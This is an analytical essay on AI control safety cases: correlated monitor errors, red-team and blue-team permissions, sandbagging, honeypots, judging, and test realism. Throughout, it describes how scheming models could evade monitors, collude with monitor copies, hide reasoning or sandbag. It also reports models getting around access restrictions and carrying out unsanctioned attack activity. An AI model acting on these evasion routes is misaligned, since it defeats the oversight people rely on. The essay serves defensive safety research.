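Clymer and colleagues thought in 2024 that a developer could easily check whether training two monitors on different data had made their mistakes uncorrelated. This is fair for unintentional mistakes, since the developer can test both monitors on the same staged attacks and count how often both miss one. Later evidence suggests the developer should expect a good deal of overlap in what they miss.

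The largest study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. On a larger leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. One pair, a language model and a version of it extended to handle images, gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions they both got wrong.

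Buying the monitor from another company does not guarantee independence either. Kim and colleagues found two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, that gave the same wrong answer on more than 99.8% of the questions both got wrong. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. A stronger monitor may therefore be less independent of the model it monitors.

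The part of the study most relevant to monitoring is where one model judged another's answers. The judges marked wrong answers as correct when they would have made the same mistake, so they overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from their own company. A monitor might overlook a flaw in an agent's code for the same reason. But agreement on quiz questions is only indirect evidence about whether a monitor would miss sabotage.

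*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about real events. It suggests overlapping training data, similar training from human feedback and similar architecture as causes. The correlations probably overstate how alike the models are, because an outcome nobody could have foreseen makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

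A common origin can matter even when developers fine-tune two models for different jobs. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) identifies a shared foundation model as a possible source of correlated errors, because its weights influence every model built on it. Traits may also pass between models through training data. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) studies how a misaligned "teacher" model can pass its behaviour to a "student" through data that looks harmless, an effect known as subliminal learning. It found that the teacher determined the direction of the change, while the data determined its strength. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) disputes how general the effect is. It attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights, and finds that it depends heavily on the prompts used in training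 and testing. Until researchers settle this, a developer who trains a monitor on another model's output can't rule out a shared trait just by reading the data.

None of these studies measures shared disloyalty. For that, the clearest case is a monitor that runs on the same model as the agent. A control argument starts by assuming that the agent is scheming, so the relevant probability is

P(monitor schemes | agent schemes)

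Suppose a developer thinks that any new model has a 5% chance of being a schemer, and the agent turns out to be one. If the monitor is an unrelated model and the two chances are independent, the chance that the monitor is also a schemer is still 5%. If the monitor is another copy of the agent, that chance could be close to 100%, because the same weights probably carry the same goals.

If a developer assumes that the agent schemes, and then reports that another copy of it, used as a monitor, passed 1,000 honeypots, the developer has shown that a probable schemer behaved well 1,000 times. This is poor evidence that the monitor is loyal. It can still support the safety case, but only as evidence that a disloyal monitor can't tell real attacks from honeypots or won't risk helping with them. In the data-poisoning example, Balesni and colleagues were therefore right to give the red team control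 of the stronger monitor despite its honeypot tests.

### What a claim of limited trust has to state

Good behaviour on one task may not carry over to a similar one. OpenAI gave its models extremely hard hacking problems and placed honeypots in the surrounding test system, which the models were not supposed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the honeypots in 55.4% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none. Astra also never tried to get around a second model that had blocked one of its commands. But when it met ordinary warnings and access restrictions in simulated office work, it looked for a way around them in 19% of runs. Those cases were mostly low-stakes, and OpenAI ran all three tests without its usual safeguards. OpenAI cautions that Astra's zero on the honeypots is limited evidence about other tasks. "Trusted to monitor" is therefore too broad a claim if the developer tested the monitor only on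 coding agents.

The claim has to specify the inputs the monitor will receive, including their length. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work by itself for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model misbehaved in ways that existing tests had missed, and OpenAI suspended access. Some of its actions looked acceptable individually but added up to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long sessions. Validating a monitor on single actions therefore does not show that it can judge a session lasting days, or that it will still be following its own instructions at the end of one.

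Balesni and colleagues say that honeypots support trust only if the pressure to misbehave is much weaker in deployment than in the tests. They are concerned about users or deployers who look for situations that bring out bad behaviour. A monitor may face the same pressure from a hostile agent, which has every reason to search for inputs that the monitor will mishandle. The honeypots therefore have to include attacks by a capable opponent as well as typical examples of harm.

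A time limit is necessary because both the work and the number of opportunities for attack change. Clymer and colleagues tie a safety case to a fixed deployment window and would require reassessment before anyone extends it. The volume of work matters as much as the date. Even if a monitor handles 1,000 honeypots without an error, its true failure rate could be as high as 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. That rate might be acceptable for a month in which a developer expects few attacks, but not for a year of heavy use.

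A model's name doesn't identify exactly which version the developer tested. OpenAI notes that its comparison figures for earlier models may come from later versions than the ones it launched, and that the scores can differ. The claim should therefore specify the exact version of the monitor, and also of the agent, because the agent produces what the monitor reads.

A suitably narrow claim might be that one version of a monitor flags at least 97% of harmful actions by one version of a coding agent, in sessions of up to eight hours in the company's code, for the next three months. If the company replaced the agent after six weeks, it would have to revalidate the monitor, even though the monitor had not changed.

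## What the red team is given, and whether it can stand in for the AI

A control evaluation measures how often the red team defeats the safeguards, but the safety case is about how often the untrusted models themselves would. Balesni and colleagues connect the two with a premise: the red team must be better at subverting the safeguards than the models it stands in for. If the premise holds, then

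P(the model's attack succeeds) ≤ P(the red team's attack succeeds)

and a low success rate for the red team sets an upper limit on the risk. If the premise is false, the red team may have failed only because it was weak.

For example, suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its safeguards contain a serious flaw, and then a red team finds no successful attacks. If the team would find such a flaw 90% of the time, the chance that the flaw exists falls to 9%. If the team would find it only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to 44%.

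### The red team's permissions

A red team's strength depends on its members' skill and the rules of the test. The rules are easier to justify because a developer can compare the red team's permissions with those the real model would have in deployment.

| Permission | What the real model would have | The risk looks too low if | The risk looks too high if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over the untrusted models' outputs | Full control of its own outputs, but perhaps no reliable way to coordinate with other models | The red team's models refuse to attack or attack badly | The red team coordinates several models perfectly |
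| Knowledge of the safeguards | Whatever it learned in training, can read at work or can infer | The model could find out something the red team doesn't know | The red team knows secrets that the model could never learn |
| Number of attempts | Few if the company shuts it down when caught, many if failures go unnoticed | The red team gives up after a few tries | The red team learns from failures that would have ended the deployment |
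| Time and computing power | Months of work by many copies, but little chance to plan unobserved | The test is too short or too small | The red team spends weeks perfecting one attack |
| AI assistance | Copies of itself and any other models it can call | Only weak models help the red team | The red team's helpers are more capable than any model in the deployment |
| Access to model internals | No direct access, and an uncertain ability to influence them | The model can influence its internals and the red team cannot | The red team trains its models against the safeguards that read the internals |

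Control over outputs matters because developers train models to refuse harmful requests. A schemer would not refuse to carry out its own plan, so a red team that counts refusals as failed attacks will underestimate the risk. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) proposes a safety case framework for models that might manipulate a company's employees. To get around refusals when testing for this ability, it suggests using a version of the model trained only to follow instructions, or giving the model extra training.

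It is hard to establish what a model knows about the safeguards. Balesni and colleagues advise developers to keep the details secret from the model and to stop its copies from accumulating and sharing what they learn. Even so, the details could have leaked into the model's training data or an internal document, and a model might infer a good deal from how people respond to its work, so a red team kept ignorant of the safeguards might know less than the model does. If the red team knows everything about the safeguards and still fails, the developer doesn't have to prove that the model knows little. Shah and colleagues list full knowledge of the safeguards among the advantages a red team could receive when it plays a malicious user, to make up for the greater effort a real attacker might make.

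The number of attempts depends on what happens after a failure. Most failed attacks would probably get the model caught, but Balesni and colleagues note that a model could make many failed attempts before anyone noticed if software automatically replaced suspicious work without involving a person. The model would learn from those failures only if it could carry information from one session to the next.

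A red team and an AI differ in how much time they have to act and plan, so a test could underestimate what the model would achieve through persistence and overestimate what it could work out in secret. Dassanayake and colleagues point out that an AI system can keep trying to manipulate many employees for a long time without getting tired. No human team can match that volume of work. But a red team can discuss its plans openly for weeks, while a scheming model has to plan where nobody will notice, perhaps only in the reasoning it can do without writing anything down.

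How much AI assistance the red team should get depends on what the deployed model can access. In the data-poisoning example, the agent can send prompts to other models through the company's internal systems, so a red team without those models would lack a resource the agent has.

A deployed model can't directly edit its internal activations, but what it reasons about affects them. It is difficult to give the red team the same degree of influence. Letting the red team train a model against the developer's own probes would give it far more influence than a deployed model has, and forbidding any such training might give it less.

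Dassanayake and colleagues doubt that researchers could ethically test blackmail, bribery or coercion on human participants, and expect that another AI system would have to play the victim. The result would then depend on how realistic that victim was. They ask for evidence that any stand-in is at least as easy to manipulate as the most susceptible employee the safeguards have to protect.

### Why people might have the edge

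In 2024, Balesni and colleagues gave four reasons why a human red team might be more capable than the models it stands in for. It can try again after a failure. It can know things the models do not, such as the company's security procedures, and use tools they lack, such as a search engine. It can also get help from trusted AI models, which would partly make up for the difference if the untrusted models were more capable than people.

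Trying again can make up for poor judgement. Suppose that 5% of the strategies a red team thinks of would defeat the safeguards, but that it can't tell which. If the strategies are independent, the chance of finding at least one that works in *k* tries is

1 − 0.95^*k*

If each independent try has a 5% chance of finding a working strategy, the red team has a 60% chance of finding at least one in 18 tries and a 92% chance in 50. With 18 tries, the team would match a model that chose a working strategy 60% of the time on its first attempt. But if every working strategy is beyond the team's understanding, its chance per try is zero and more tries don't help.

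With repeated attempts, the attack with the best results may also just have been lucky. If a red team runs 20 different attacks 100 times each, and every one has a true success rate of 1%, there is about an 81% chance that at least one will succeed in 3 or more of its 100 runs. The developer can correct for this by running the best-scoring attack again and counting only the new results.

The other advantages depend on the deployment. The agent in the data-poisoning example might find the security procedures in the company's internal messages. A search engine would give the red team an advantage over that agent, but not over one that browses the web as part of its job. Trusted models may not help the red team much, since they are usually weak.

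Balesni and colleagues know of no reliable way to show that a red team can stand in for the AI, and they are unsure whether one could for sufficiently capable systems. A developer could give the red team and the model the same challenges and compare their scores. But a scheming model might deliberately underperform, so the comparison would need the same protection against sandbagging as a test of the ability to scheme. The challenges would also have to involve defeating safeguards unnoticed, since someone who is good at open puzzles may not be good at that.

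### When the red team gets too much

A developer who is unsure what a model could do might give the red team every permission. If the blue team then has no chance of winning, as Balesni and colleagues feared in the last round of their example, the test can't distinguish good safeguards from bad ones, since the red team might win 95% of the time against both.

Several smaller advantages can together cause the same problem. Shah and colleagues suggest loosening the thresholds at which safeguards respond. Dassanayake and colleagues suggest giving the model extra tools or ways of contacting employees, or leaving out some of the safeguards. Suppose a real model would succeed 0.3% of the time, and three cautious assumptions each triple the measured rate. The measured rate would then be 8.1%, and a developer with a limit of 1% would reject safeguards that were good enough.

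A test that gives the red team generous permissions is still very informative when the blue team wins, because safeguards that withstand an overpowered red team should also withstand a weaker one. A developer can therefore start with generous permissions and stop testing if the safeguards hold. If they fail, the developer can withdraw a permission and test again, but then needs separate evidence that the real model lacks whatever that permission provided.

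The strength of the evidence needed depends on how much the permission helps. Let *r* be the red team's success rate without the permission, *R* its success rate with it, and *q* the chance that the real model has the ability after all. The risk from an attack is then

(1 − *q*) × *r* + *q* × *R*

To keep this below a limit *T*, the developer needs

*q* < (*T* − *r*) / (*R* − *r*)

Suppose the limit is 1% and the red team succeeds 0.5% of the time without the permission. If it succeeds 40% of the time with the permission, the developer has to be almost 99% sure that the model lacks the ability. If it succeeds only 5% of the time, 89% is enough. The generous test is therefore worth running even when the blue team is likely to lose, because the result shows how strong the separate evidence must be. Balesni and colleagues do not include this test in their example.

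### What a failed attack can show

Even with the right permissions, a red team is better at finding problems than at ruling them out, because its failure to find a weakness doesn't prove that none exists. Shah and colleagues make this point about stress tests, in which a red team tries to show that an assumption behind a safety plan is false. They consider attack methods that nobody has thought of a key risk, but they still count a failed search by a well-resourced team with good incentives as some evidence of safety.

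They give an example from image recognition, where many papers at a 2018 machine learning conference relied on a similar idea to protect image classifiers from pictures designed to fool them. Although the defences had not become weaker, within a few months Athalye and colleagues had developed better attacks that completely defeated six of seven such defences and partly defeated the seventh.

A control safety case could fail in the same way after deployment, and the model itself might find the better attack. On human misuse, Shah and colleagues also acknowledge that current red teaming can measure how hard it is to access a dangerous capability, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research.

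### Where the premise breaks down

In Dassanayake and colleagues' framework, the developer has to show that the red team's attacks are at least as good as the model's. To support this claim, they suggest giving the red team inside information about the safeguards or the people it will try to manipulate, and documenting how thoroughly it searched for attacks. But they expect control arguments to fail eventually, because the claim becomes difficult to justify once a system's abilities are comparable to those of human experts. A developer would then have to argue that the model is trustworthy, and they consider the current evidence for such arguments insufficient for highly capable models.

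The premise can fail for one skill before it fails for others. On persuasion, Dassanayake and colleagues cite one study in which GPT-4 outperformed people in 64% of structured debates, and another in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more persuasive than people who had a financial incentive to persuade. Both models are now old, so human red teams may have been less persuasive than the AI for some time. Still, Dassanayake and colleagues thought it unlikely in 2025 that existing systems could carry out advanced manipulation attacks.

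Hacking is another relevant skill, because many safeguards restrict what a model can reach on a company's network. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that by December, two OpenAI models had broken into AISI's hardest simulated network, Zero Energy, in every completed run. Zero Energy had stronger security than the earlier network, and AISI had not deliberately left a way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt to break into Zero Energy.

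GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. If the runs were independent, its true success rate under those conditions was above about 78%, with 95% confidence. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing power, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). If every run cost that little, a hundred attempts would cost about $5,000, far less than a company would pay a team of security experts for the same amount of work.

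However, the conditions favoured the models. Thesis9 notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the models' own cyber safeguards. A schemer inside a company would have to avoid detection as well as break in. The results are therefore better evidence about safeguards that restrict access than about monitoring.

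The best human experts may still be ahead on the hardest tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests in which models had to find unknown weaknesses in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the "Elite" category. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that the best human team solved more challenges than the best AI team in a 2026 hacking contest held before the Zero Energy results.

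A safety case can rely on this lead only if the red team includes people that skilled. The comparison also goes out of date quickly. A developer who had shown that its red team was better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol would have had to repeat the comparison for GPT-6 Astra.

### Letting AI attack the safeguards

If people can't match the model, AI could do the red teaming instead. Red teams already use the untrusted models to carry out attacks, but people usually choose the strategies, and a more capable model might produce better ones.

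There is some evidence that strong teams benefit from AI. Help Net Security reports that 17 of the top 25 teams in the hacking contest used AI agents, and that agents were most common among teams that were already strong. This doesn't prove that the agents caused the good results, because the best teams may have adopted them first. The contestants also had no reason to suspect that their agents were trying to lose.

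A developer testing for scheming has reason to suspect that an AI red team is holding back. The surest way to match the untrusted model's abilities is to use the same model as the red team, but a schemer would have an incentive to reveal a few weak attacks and hide its best one. Suppose a red team of AI models would find a serious flaw 90% of the time if it tried, but there is a 20% chance that it is holding back and would report nothing. It would then report the flaw only 72% of the time. If it reported nothing, the chance of a flaw would fall from 50% to 22%, instead of to 9%.

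The possibility of sandbagging affects only how to interpret an untrusted model's failures. When the model proposes an attack, people can test whether it works, whatever the model's motives, so a developer can use the model to discover weaknesses without trusting it to try its best. But the developer has to show that the model was not sandbagging before presenting its failure to find attacks as evidence that the safeguards are sound.

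Training could help with this, as it does in tests of other abilities. The developer could fine-tune the model on the best attacks people have found, then reward it for finding better ones. As in the experiments by Ryd and colleagues, this would probably work less well if the model could tell training from deployment. Also, nobody has a list of the best possible attacks to check the result against.

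Trusted models avoid the problem of motives, but they may be too weak to find what the untrusted model would. A strong model from another company might be less likely to share the untrusted model's goals. However, the two models could still have the same blind spots, as the research on correlated errors suggests, and the developer would have to trust the other company's model with detailed knowledge of the safeguards.

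An AI red team creates a risk because it learns how the safeguards work and practises defeating them. The developer therefore has to keep the red team's notes away from the deployed models and out of future training data.

The red-teaming model also has to stay within the limits of the test. AISI found in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attack activity in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models did. AISI has also published an incident report about unsanctioned behaviour by an agent during a routine cyber evaluation. An AI red team therefore needs safeguards, and the developer needs a reason to believe that they work. This is easier in an isolated environment with no access to real systems, where the developer can set much stricter limits than a useful deployment would allow. The limits must still leave the model everything it would need to find an attack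 that works in deployment.

### A written description of the adversary

Nuclear power plants have a related problem, because they have to prepare for real attackers but can't use them to test their security. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore writes a specification called a design basis threat, which its *Design-basis threat (DBT)* defines as "a description of the type, composition, and capabilities of an adversary" that a security system has to protect against. Such descriptions have been part of US regulations since 1979, and the NRC requires plants to defend against the adversary "with high assurance".

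The public description, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose and scope*, is of attackers who have military training, are willing to die, and know enough to find the equipment they need to reach. They may come as one group or as several groups using different entrances. They have automatic weapons, explosives and vehicles. Someone inside the plant may help them by passing on information or by taking an active part, such as disabling alarms. Plants also have to consider vehicle bombs, internal threats and cyber attacks.

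A control safety case could describe its adversary in the same way, by stating what the model knows about the safeguards, which tools it has, how many copies can act together, whether a monitor might help it, and how many failed attempts it can learn from. The developer would then derive the red team's permissions from this description instead of arguing about them separately for each attack.

A written description also makes omissions visible. When the NRC revised its description of the threat in 2007, it included attacks by land, water and the internet but not by air, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC updates terrorism regulations*. People who think plants should prepare for an attack from the air can point to the gap. Likewise, if a developer wrote down its assumption that a model could not influence its own internals, critics could ask for the evidence.

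Some details have to stay secret. The NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2005), the proposal for that revision, places the specifics in "adversary characteristics documents" that are not public. In the final rule, the NRC (2007) explains that each plant uses the threat to develop a defence for its own site. AI developers have another reason to publish only a general description, because a future model might learn the details from its training data.

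The comparison is limited because a plant's attackers are people. Others with similar training can play them in an exercise, and their abilities are unlikely to change much in a year. An AI adversary can improve with every new model, and eventually no human team may be able to play it. The NRC took about 16 months to turn its proposal into a final rule. In half that time, AISI went from testing the first model to beat a weakly defended network to testing two that could reliably beat a much better defended one. A description of an AI adversary would therefore have to expire whenever the developer changed the model or gave it new tools.

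A design basis threat also limits what a plant has to withstand, and the regulator can set that limit below the strongest attack anyone can imagine. An AI developer doesn't have that freedom, because its safety case has to cover the model it plans to deploy. If the adversary in the written description is weaker than that model, the safeguards could pass every test based on that description and still fail in use.

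## What the blue team is given, and who judges the test

After specifying what the adversary can do, a developer has to decide what the defenders can do. The blue team's resources have to match what the company's staff will have once the model is in use. Any advantage that exists only in the test makes the red team lose more often than a real schemer would, so the risk estimate comes out too low. This mistake is more likely to go unnoticed than giving the red team too much freedom, because a developer has less reason to question a good result than a bad one.

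| Resource | How a test can give the blue team too much |
|---|---|
| Trusted models | The monitor checks every action, but the company will only pay for it to check some |
| Human reviewers | Experts take as long as they like over each case, but staff on a rota will have a few minutes |
| False alarms | The safeguards flag more honest work than users or managers would tolerate |
| Logs | The test records everything, but some tools used in deployment keep no records |
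| Visible reasoning | The monitor reads reasoning that the deployed model may not write down |
| Model internals | The blue team uses tools that are too slow or expensive for the full volume of work |
| Authority | The blue team stops the agent at the first alarm, but real staff would have to ask a manager |

A test can easily assume the wrong amount of time for human review. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions a day and the safeguards send the most suspicious 0.5% to reviewers, the same share as in the first round of the data-poisoning example. Reviewing these 500 cases for ten minutes each would take 83 hours, a full day's work for ten or eleven reviewers. If the company employs only three, each case gets less than three minutes, and a miss rate measured at ten minutes per case no longer applies.

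The result also depends on how many false alarms the company will accept. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of attacks when it may flag 2% of honest actions, but only 90% when it may flag 0.5%. If the test allows the higher rate and the deployment only the lower one, the risk in the data-poisoning example is about 5.2% instead of 0.75%.

Tests also tend to contain far more attacks than real work does. Reviewers expect to find something when half the cases in a test are attacks, but if a real agent attacks once in 100,000 actions, they will see at most one genuine attack among the day's 500 cases. A realistic test would make attacks about that rare, but reviewers would then spend most of their time on harmless cases.

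The data-poisoning estimate also assumes that the company shuts the agent down as soon as it catches an attack. Shah and colleagues think that a monitor would have to be extremely precise before its alarms alone could justify a shutdown, and they expect even high-confidence alarms to lead to an audit in most cases. If the agent keeps working during the audit, it has more chances to attack. But stopping it can do damage if it is running something that needs constant adjustment. Shah and colleagues suggest regular drills in which a safer system takes over, which would show whether the blue team can actually stop the agent.

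### Keeping the details of attacks from the blue team

Balesni and colleagues suggest restricting what the blue team learns about successful attacks. They want safeguards that also work against attacks the red team never tried, and a blue team that knows exactly how it lost may fix only that weakness.

Suppose 20 kinds of attack would defeat the safeguards and the red team finds five. A blue team given full details of those five could block them and pass a repeat of the same test while the other 15 still worked. The details would also give the blue team an advantage that the company's defenders won't have, since a schemer won't tell them its plan in advance.

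The drawback is that people struggle to fix a weakness they don't understand. A developer could tell the blue team what kind of harm got through and which safeguard failed, then test the repaired safeguards only on attacks the team has not seen. Someone outside the blue team would have to keep the full record.

### An auditing game with different levels of access

In a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, access to information largely decided who succeeded. As Shah and colleagues describe it, a red team trained a language model to exploit known biases in a reward model (a system that scores a model's answers during training) and not to reveal this objective. Blue teams that did not know the objective then audited the model with techniques that included behavioural tests, tools for examining its internals and analysis of its training data.

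Several teams identified both the objective and the biases involved. They relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without the data failed. This is probably because the red team had trained the model to hide its objective, so questioning it revealed little, while the training data still contained traces of what had shaped the model.

Only one team lacked the data, so some of the difference may have come from skill or luck. More access doesn't always help that much. In Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging game, being allowed to train the models only raised the blue team's score from one to two correct classifications out of five.

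The game also differs from a control evaluation in the blue team's task. Marks and colleagues asked their teams to work out what was wrong with a model, whereas the blue team in a control evaluation has to stop harmful actions. It can block a poisoned dataset without knowing why the agent poisoned it. Marks and colleagues also planted the objective, so its cause was in the training data for the teams to find. A goal that no one intended the model to develop might leave no such evidence.

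The game suggests that control evaluations should report what a blue team was allowed to see and do along with its success. A developer's own staff can usually look at the training data, but a company that builds its product on another firm's model usually can't. That company could not rely on a result from a blue team that had seen the data.

### Access to model internals

Reading a model's reasoning is becoming less useful to the blue team because, as AISI found, models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Developers are therefore turning to tools that examine models' internal activity. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from its long-term aim of fully understanding neural networks to work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months, and Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that one reason is this growth in unwritten reasoning.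 Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

Some of the team's tools translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already runs monitors based on them in production, but Lindsey says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A blue team at Anthropic could fairly use them in a test, since the real defenders have them. But an argument that depends mainly on probes, like the one in the last round of the data-poisoning example, would give such tools a role that their builders advise against. A developer can show readers how much the case depends on these new techniques by running the test again with the internal tools switched off and reporting how far the red team's success rate rises, for example from 0.75% to 10%.

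Shah and colleagues point out that probes take very little compute to run, because the model has already done most of the computation in processing the text. They also class probes as a low-confidence technique. A probe shows that a pattern of activity tends to accompany a concept, but doesn't confirm that the model uses that pattern when it acts.

A tool may also become less reliable if the developer has used it in training. If the developer trains a model until a detector stops raising alarms, the model may have learned to behave better or to avoid the detector. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend using different techniques to train a model and to check it afterwards. They don't generally object to using the same technique for the check and for monitoring. A developer could still accidentally weaken a monitor, for instance by choosing the version of a model that sets it off least, but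 Shah and colleagues expect this effect to be small. To show that the blue team's tools still work, a safety case would need to record which ones the developer used in training.

### What the judge decides

The judge in Balesni and colleagues' scheme decides whether each proposed attack is serious, testable and fair, then weighs the evidence from the test. After deployment, the judge can respond to a new attack by pausing or restricting the system at once, or can ask for more tests first. The judge may also consider how earlier rounds went.

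The judge has the most influence over the risk estimate when ruling on whether an attack is fair, because that ruling settles what the red team may know and do. The contest ends when the red team has no proposals left that the judge will accept, so a judge who is too quick to call attacks unfair can end it while the safeguards still have serious flaws. Wrongly rejecting one good attack in five does as much damage as if the red team held back one time in five.

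Fixed rules would leave less to the judge's discretion. In the sandbagging game, a referee enforced the limits on both teams, and Taylor and colleagues set exact conditions for a clear win. The blue team had to put the chance of sandbagging at 90% or more for every sandbagger and at 50% or less for every benign model. It also had to support each accusation with evidence that scored at least four out of seven for legibility. Before anyone sees a result, a developer could likewise set the highest acceptable attack success rate and the minimum number of attacks.

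The referee in the sandbagging exercise had an easier job in one respect, because the red team had built the models and knew which ones were sandbagging. In a control evaluation, nobody can give the judge the right answer. The judge has to decide whether a failed attack shows that the safeguards are strong or that the red team is weak, and fixed thresholds can't settle that.

### Paying people to find flaws

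A red team that finds a serious flaw may delay a product its employer wants to release. Balesni and colleagues suggest several ways to give both teams the right incentives, but they consider the problem open.

They propose paying the red team more for finding larger flaws and not tying its pay to the developer's success. For instance, red-team members might hold no stock options. The team could also include outsiders from government institutes or specialist organisations, and its employer could encourage people to report flaws even when this is costly.

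These measures work best together. Suppose a red-team member holds $1 million in shares and expects a delayed release to cut their value by 5%. Reporting a flaw that delays the release would cost that person $50,000, far more than a $20,000 bonus would cover. Removing the shares solves this problem without any bonus. A team paid for each flaw may also prefer finding many easy flaws to finding one hard one. Paying more for more serious flaws helps only if someone can judge their seriousness fairly.

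The suggestions for the blue team are partly the reverse of those for the red team. Blue-team members might own shares, so that they care about the company's long-term interests. The company could also pay them more if the red team gives up after fewer rounds, or if few serious incidents happen over the following years. It might choose some members because they are worried about the threat, or let concerned staff volunteer.

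Both kinds of bonus could backfire. A blue team that earns more from a short contest has a reason to argue that good attacks are unfair, which puts pressure on the judge. A blue team that earns more when there are few incidents has a reason not to notice them, so somebody else should count them. Balesni and colleagues propose no incentives for the judge, although both teams' pay could depend on the judge's rulings.

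### Who could judge a developer's case

The simplest arrangement is for the developer to appoint a judge from its own staff, who would already understand the system and have access to its secrets. But that person would share the company's interest in releasing the model. An outside firm has less of a stake in the release, though it may want the developer to hire it again. To limit conflicts of interest, Apollo Research takes staff off an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the organisation under test. Balesni and colleagues suggest the same remedy for the red team.

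Few organisations could judge the test. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that there are few outside assessors and that their methods are inconsistent. A government institute such as AISI doesn't depend on developers for its income, but AISI considers the science too young for independent evaluations to certify that a system is safe. A judge could still reject a weak safety case because of one working attack.

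Outside assessors have often had little time. Some had no access before a model's release, some had less than a week, and others had more than 20 working days. A week would be too short for a contest in which the blue team rebuilds its safeguards after each defeat.

They also need to see more than scores. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives two examples. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after reviewers read the runs and discounted those in which the model had exploited a shortcut. In the other, GPT-5.5 answered correctly even when it had a reason to sandbag, which looked reassuring, but Apollo Research read its reasoning and found signs in 52% of those samples that it suspected a test of its alignment. OpenAI has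 given both organisations access to reasoning traces since GPT-5. The playbook leaves open how outsiders should test claims about misalignment.

In September 2026, leading AI companies promised some outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomes this, but warns that it may achieve little if the evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies give their findings little weight. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a small trial in which six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and look for attempts by models to undermine their own safeguards or those of their successors. OpenAI has agreed that they may publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work, which is a much weaker power than a judge's power to pause a deployment.

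Evaluators working inside an AI company could still settle facts that a judge needs. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) lists claims that these evaluators could check, including whether monitors cover every internal use of a model, would detect a rogue deployment and are trusted. Testing the finished model could not establish any of these. Many risks depend on a company's procedures and controls as much as on the model, as Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues.

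### How realistic the test has to be

In 2024, a researcher at Anthropic sketched a control argument that assumed the developer could generate test situations the model could not tell from real use. A commenter called this a strong assumption and gave the example of a user asking a model to proofread an unpublished graduate textbook on number theory. Producing many convincing inputs of that kind would have taken a lot of work. It probably takes less now, but spotting a fake is often still easier than making one.

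Perfect fakes would not be enough to keep the model guessing either. If a model meets *T* test situations and *D* real ones, and cannot tell them apart, the chance that any one of them is real is

*D* / (*D* + *T*)

With 10,000 tests and 10 million real situations, a model that knew roughly how much testing developers do could assume every situation was real and be right 99.9% of the time.

Another commenter argued that most control evaluations don't need this assumption. The red team orders or trains the model to attack, so it doesn't matter whether the model knows the situation is fake. The test does need to be at least as easy to attack as the real deployment, with at least as many good opportunities and work that is at least as confusing for the monitor.

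A defender of the assumption replied that a model which recognises the test might attack badly on purpose. This is a real danger, but making the test realistic would not remove it, because the red team has to tell the model to attack anyway. The developer has to address this sandbagging through training and other elicitation methods.

Realism matters much more when the evidence is a model's unprompted behaviour, as it is when an untrusted model serves as the monitor. That monitor must not be able to tell a staged attack from a genuine one. A developer can make the two harder to tell apart by inserting a fake attack into records of real work, so that everything except the attack is authentic.

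The attacks are harder to get right. In AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), a single monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of the successful attacks, depending on how the artificial attacks were generated. If the automated monitoring in the data-poisoning example were that uncertain, the final risk could be anywhere from about 0.35% to 11.7% with the same safeguards and reviewers. AISI considers it an unsolved problem to show that artificial attacks represent what a harmful agent would do in deployment. Until someone solves it, a cautious judge would use the result from the method that beat the monitor most often, because a schemer would have no reason to choose a weaker one.

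### Keeping the result valid after the test

A control evaluation measures the safeguards at the time of the test, and Balesni and colleagues list several ways the safeguards can get worse later. Reviewers may pay less attention after months of routine work without an incident. In the data-poisoning example, if reviewers began to miss 5% of the attacks they saw instead of 0.5%, the risk would rise from 0.75% to about 3%, even if nothing else changed.

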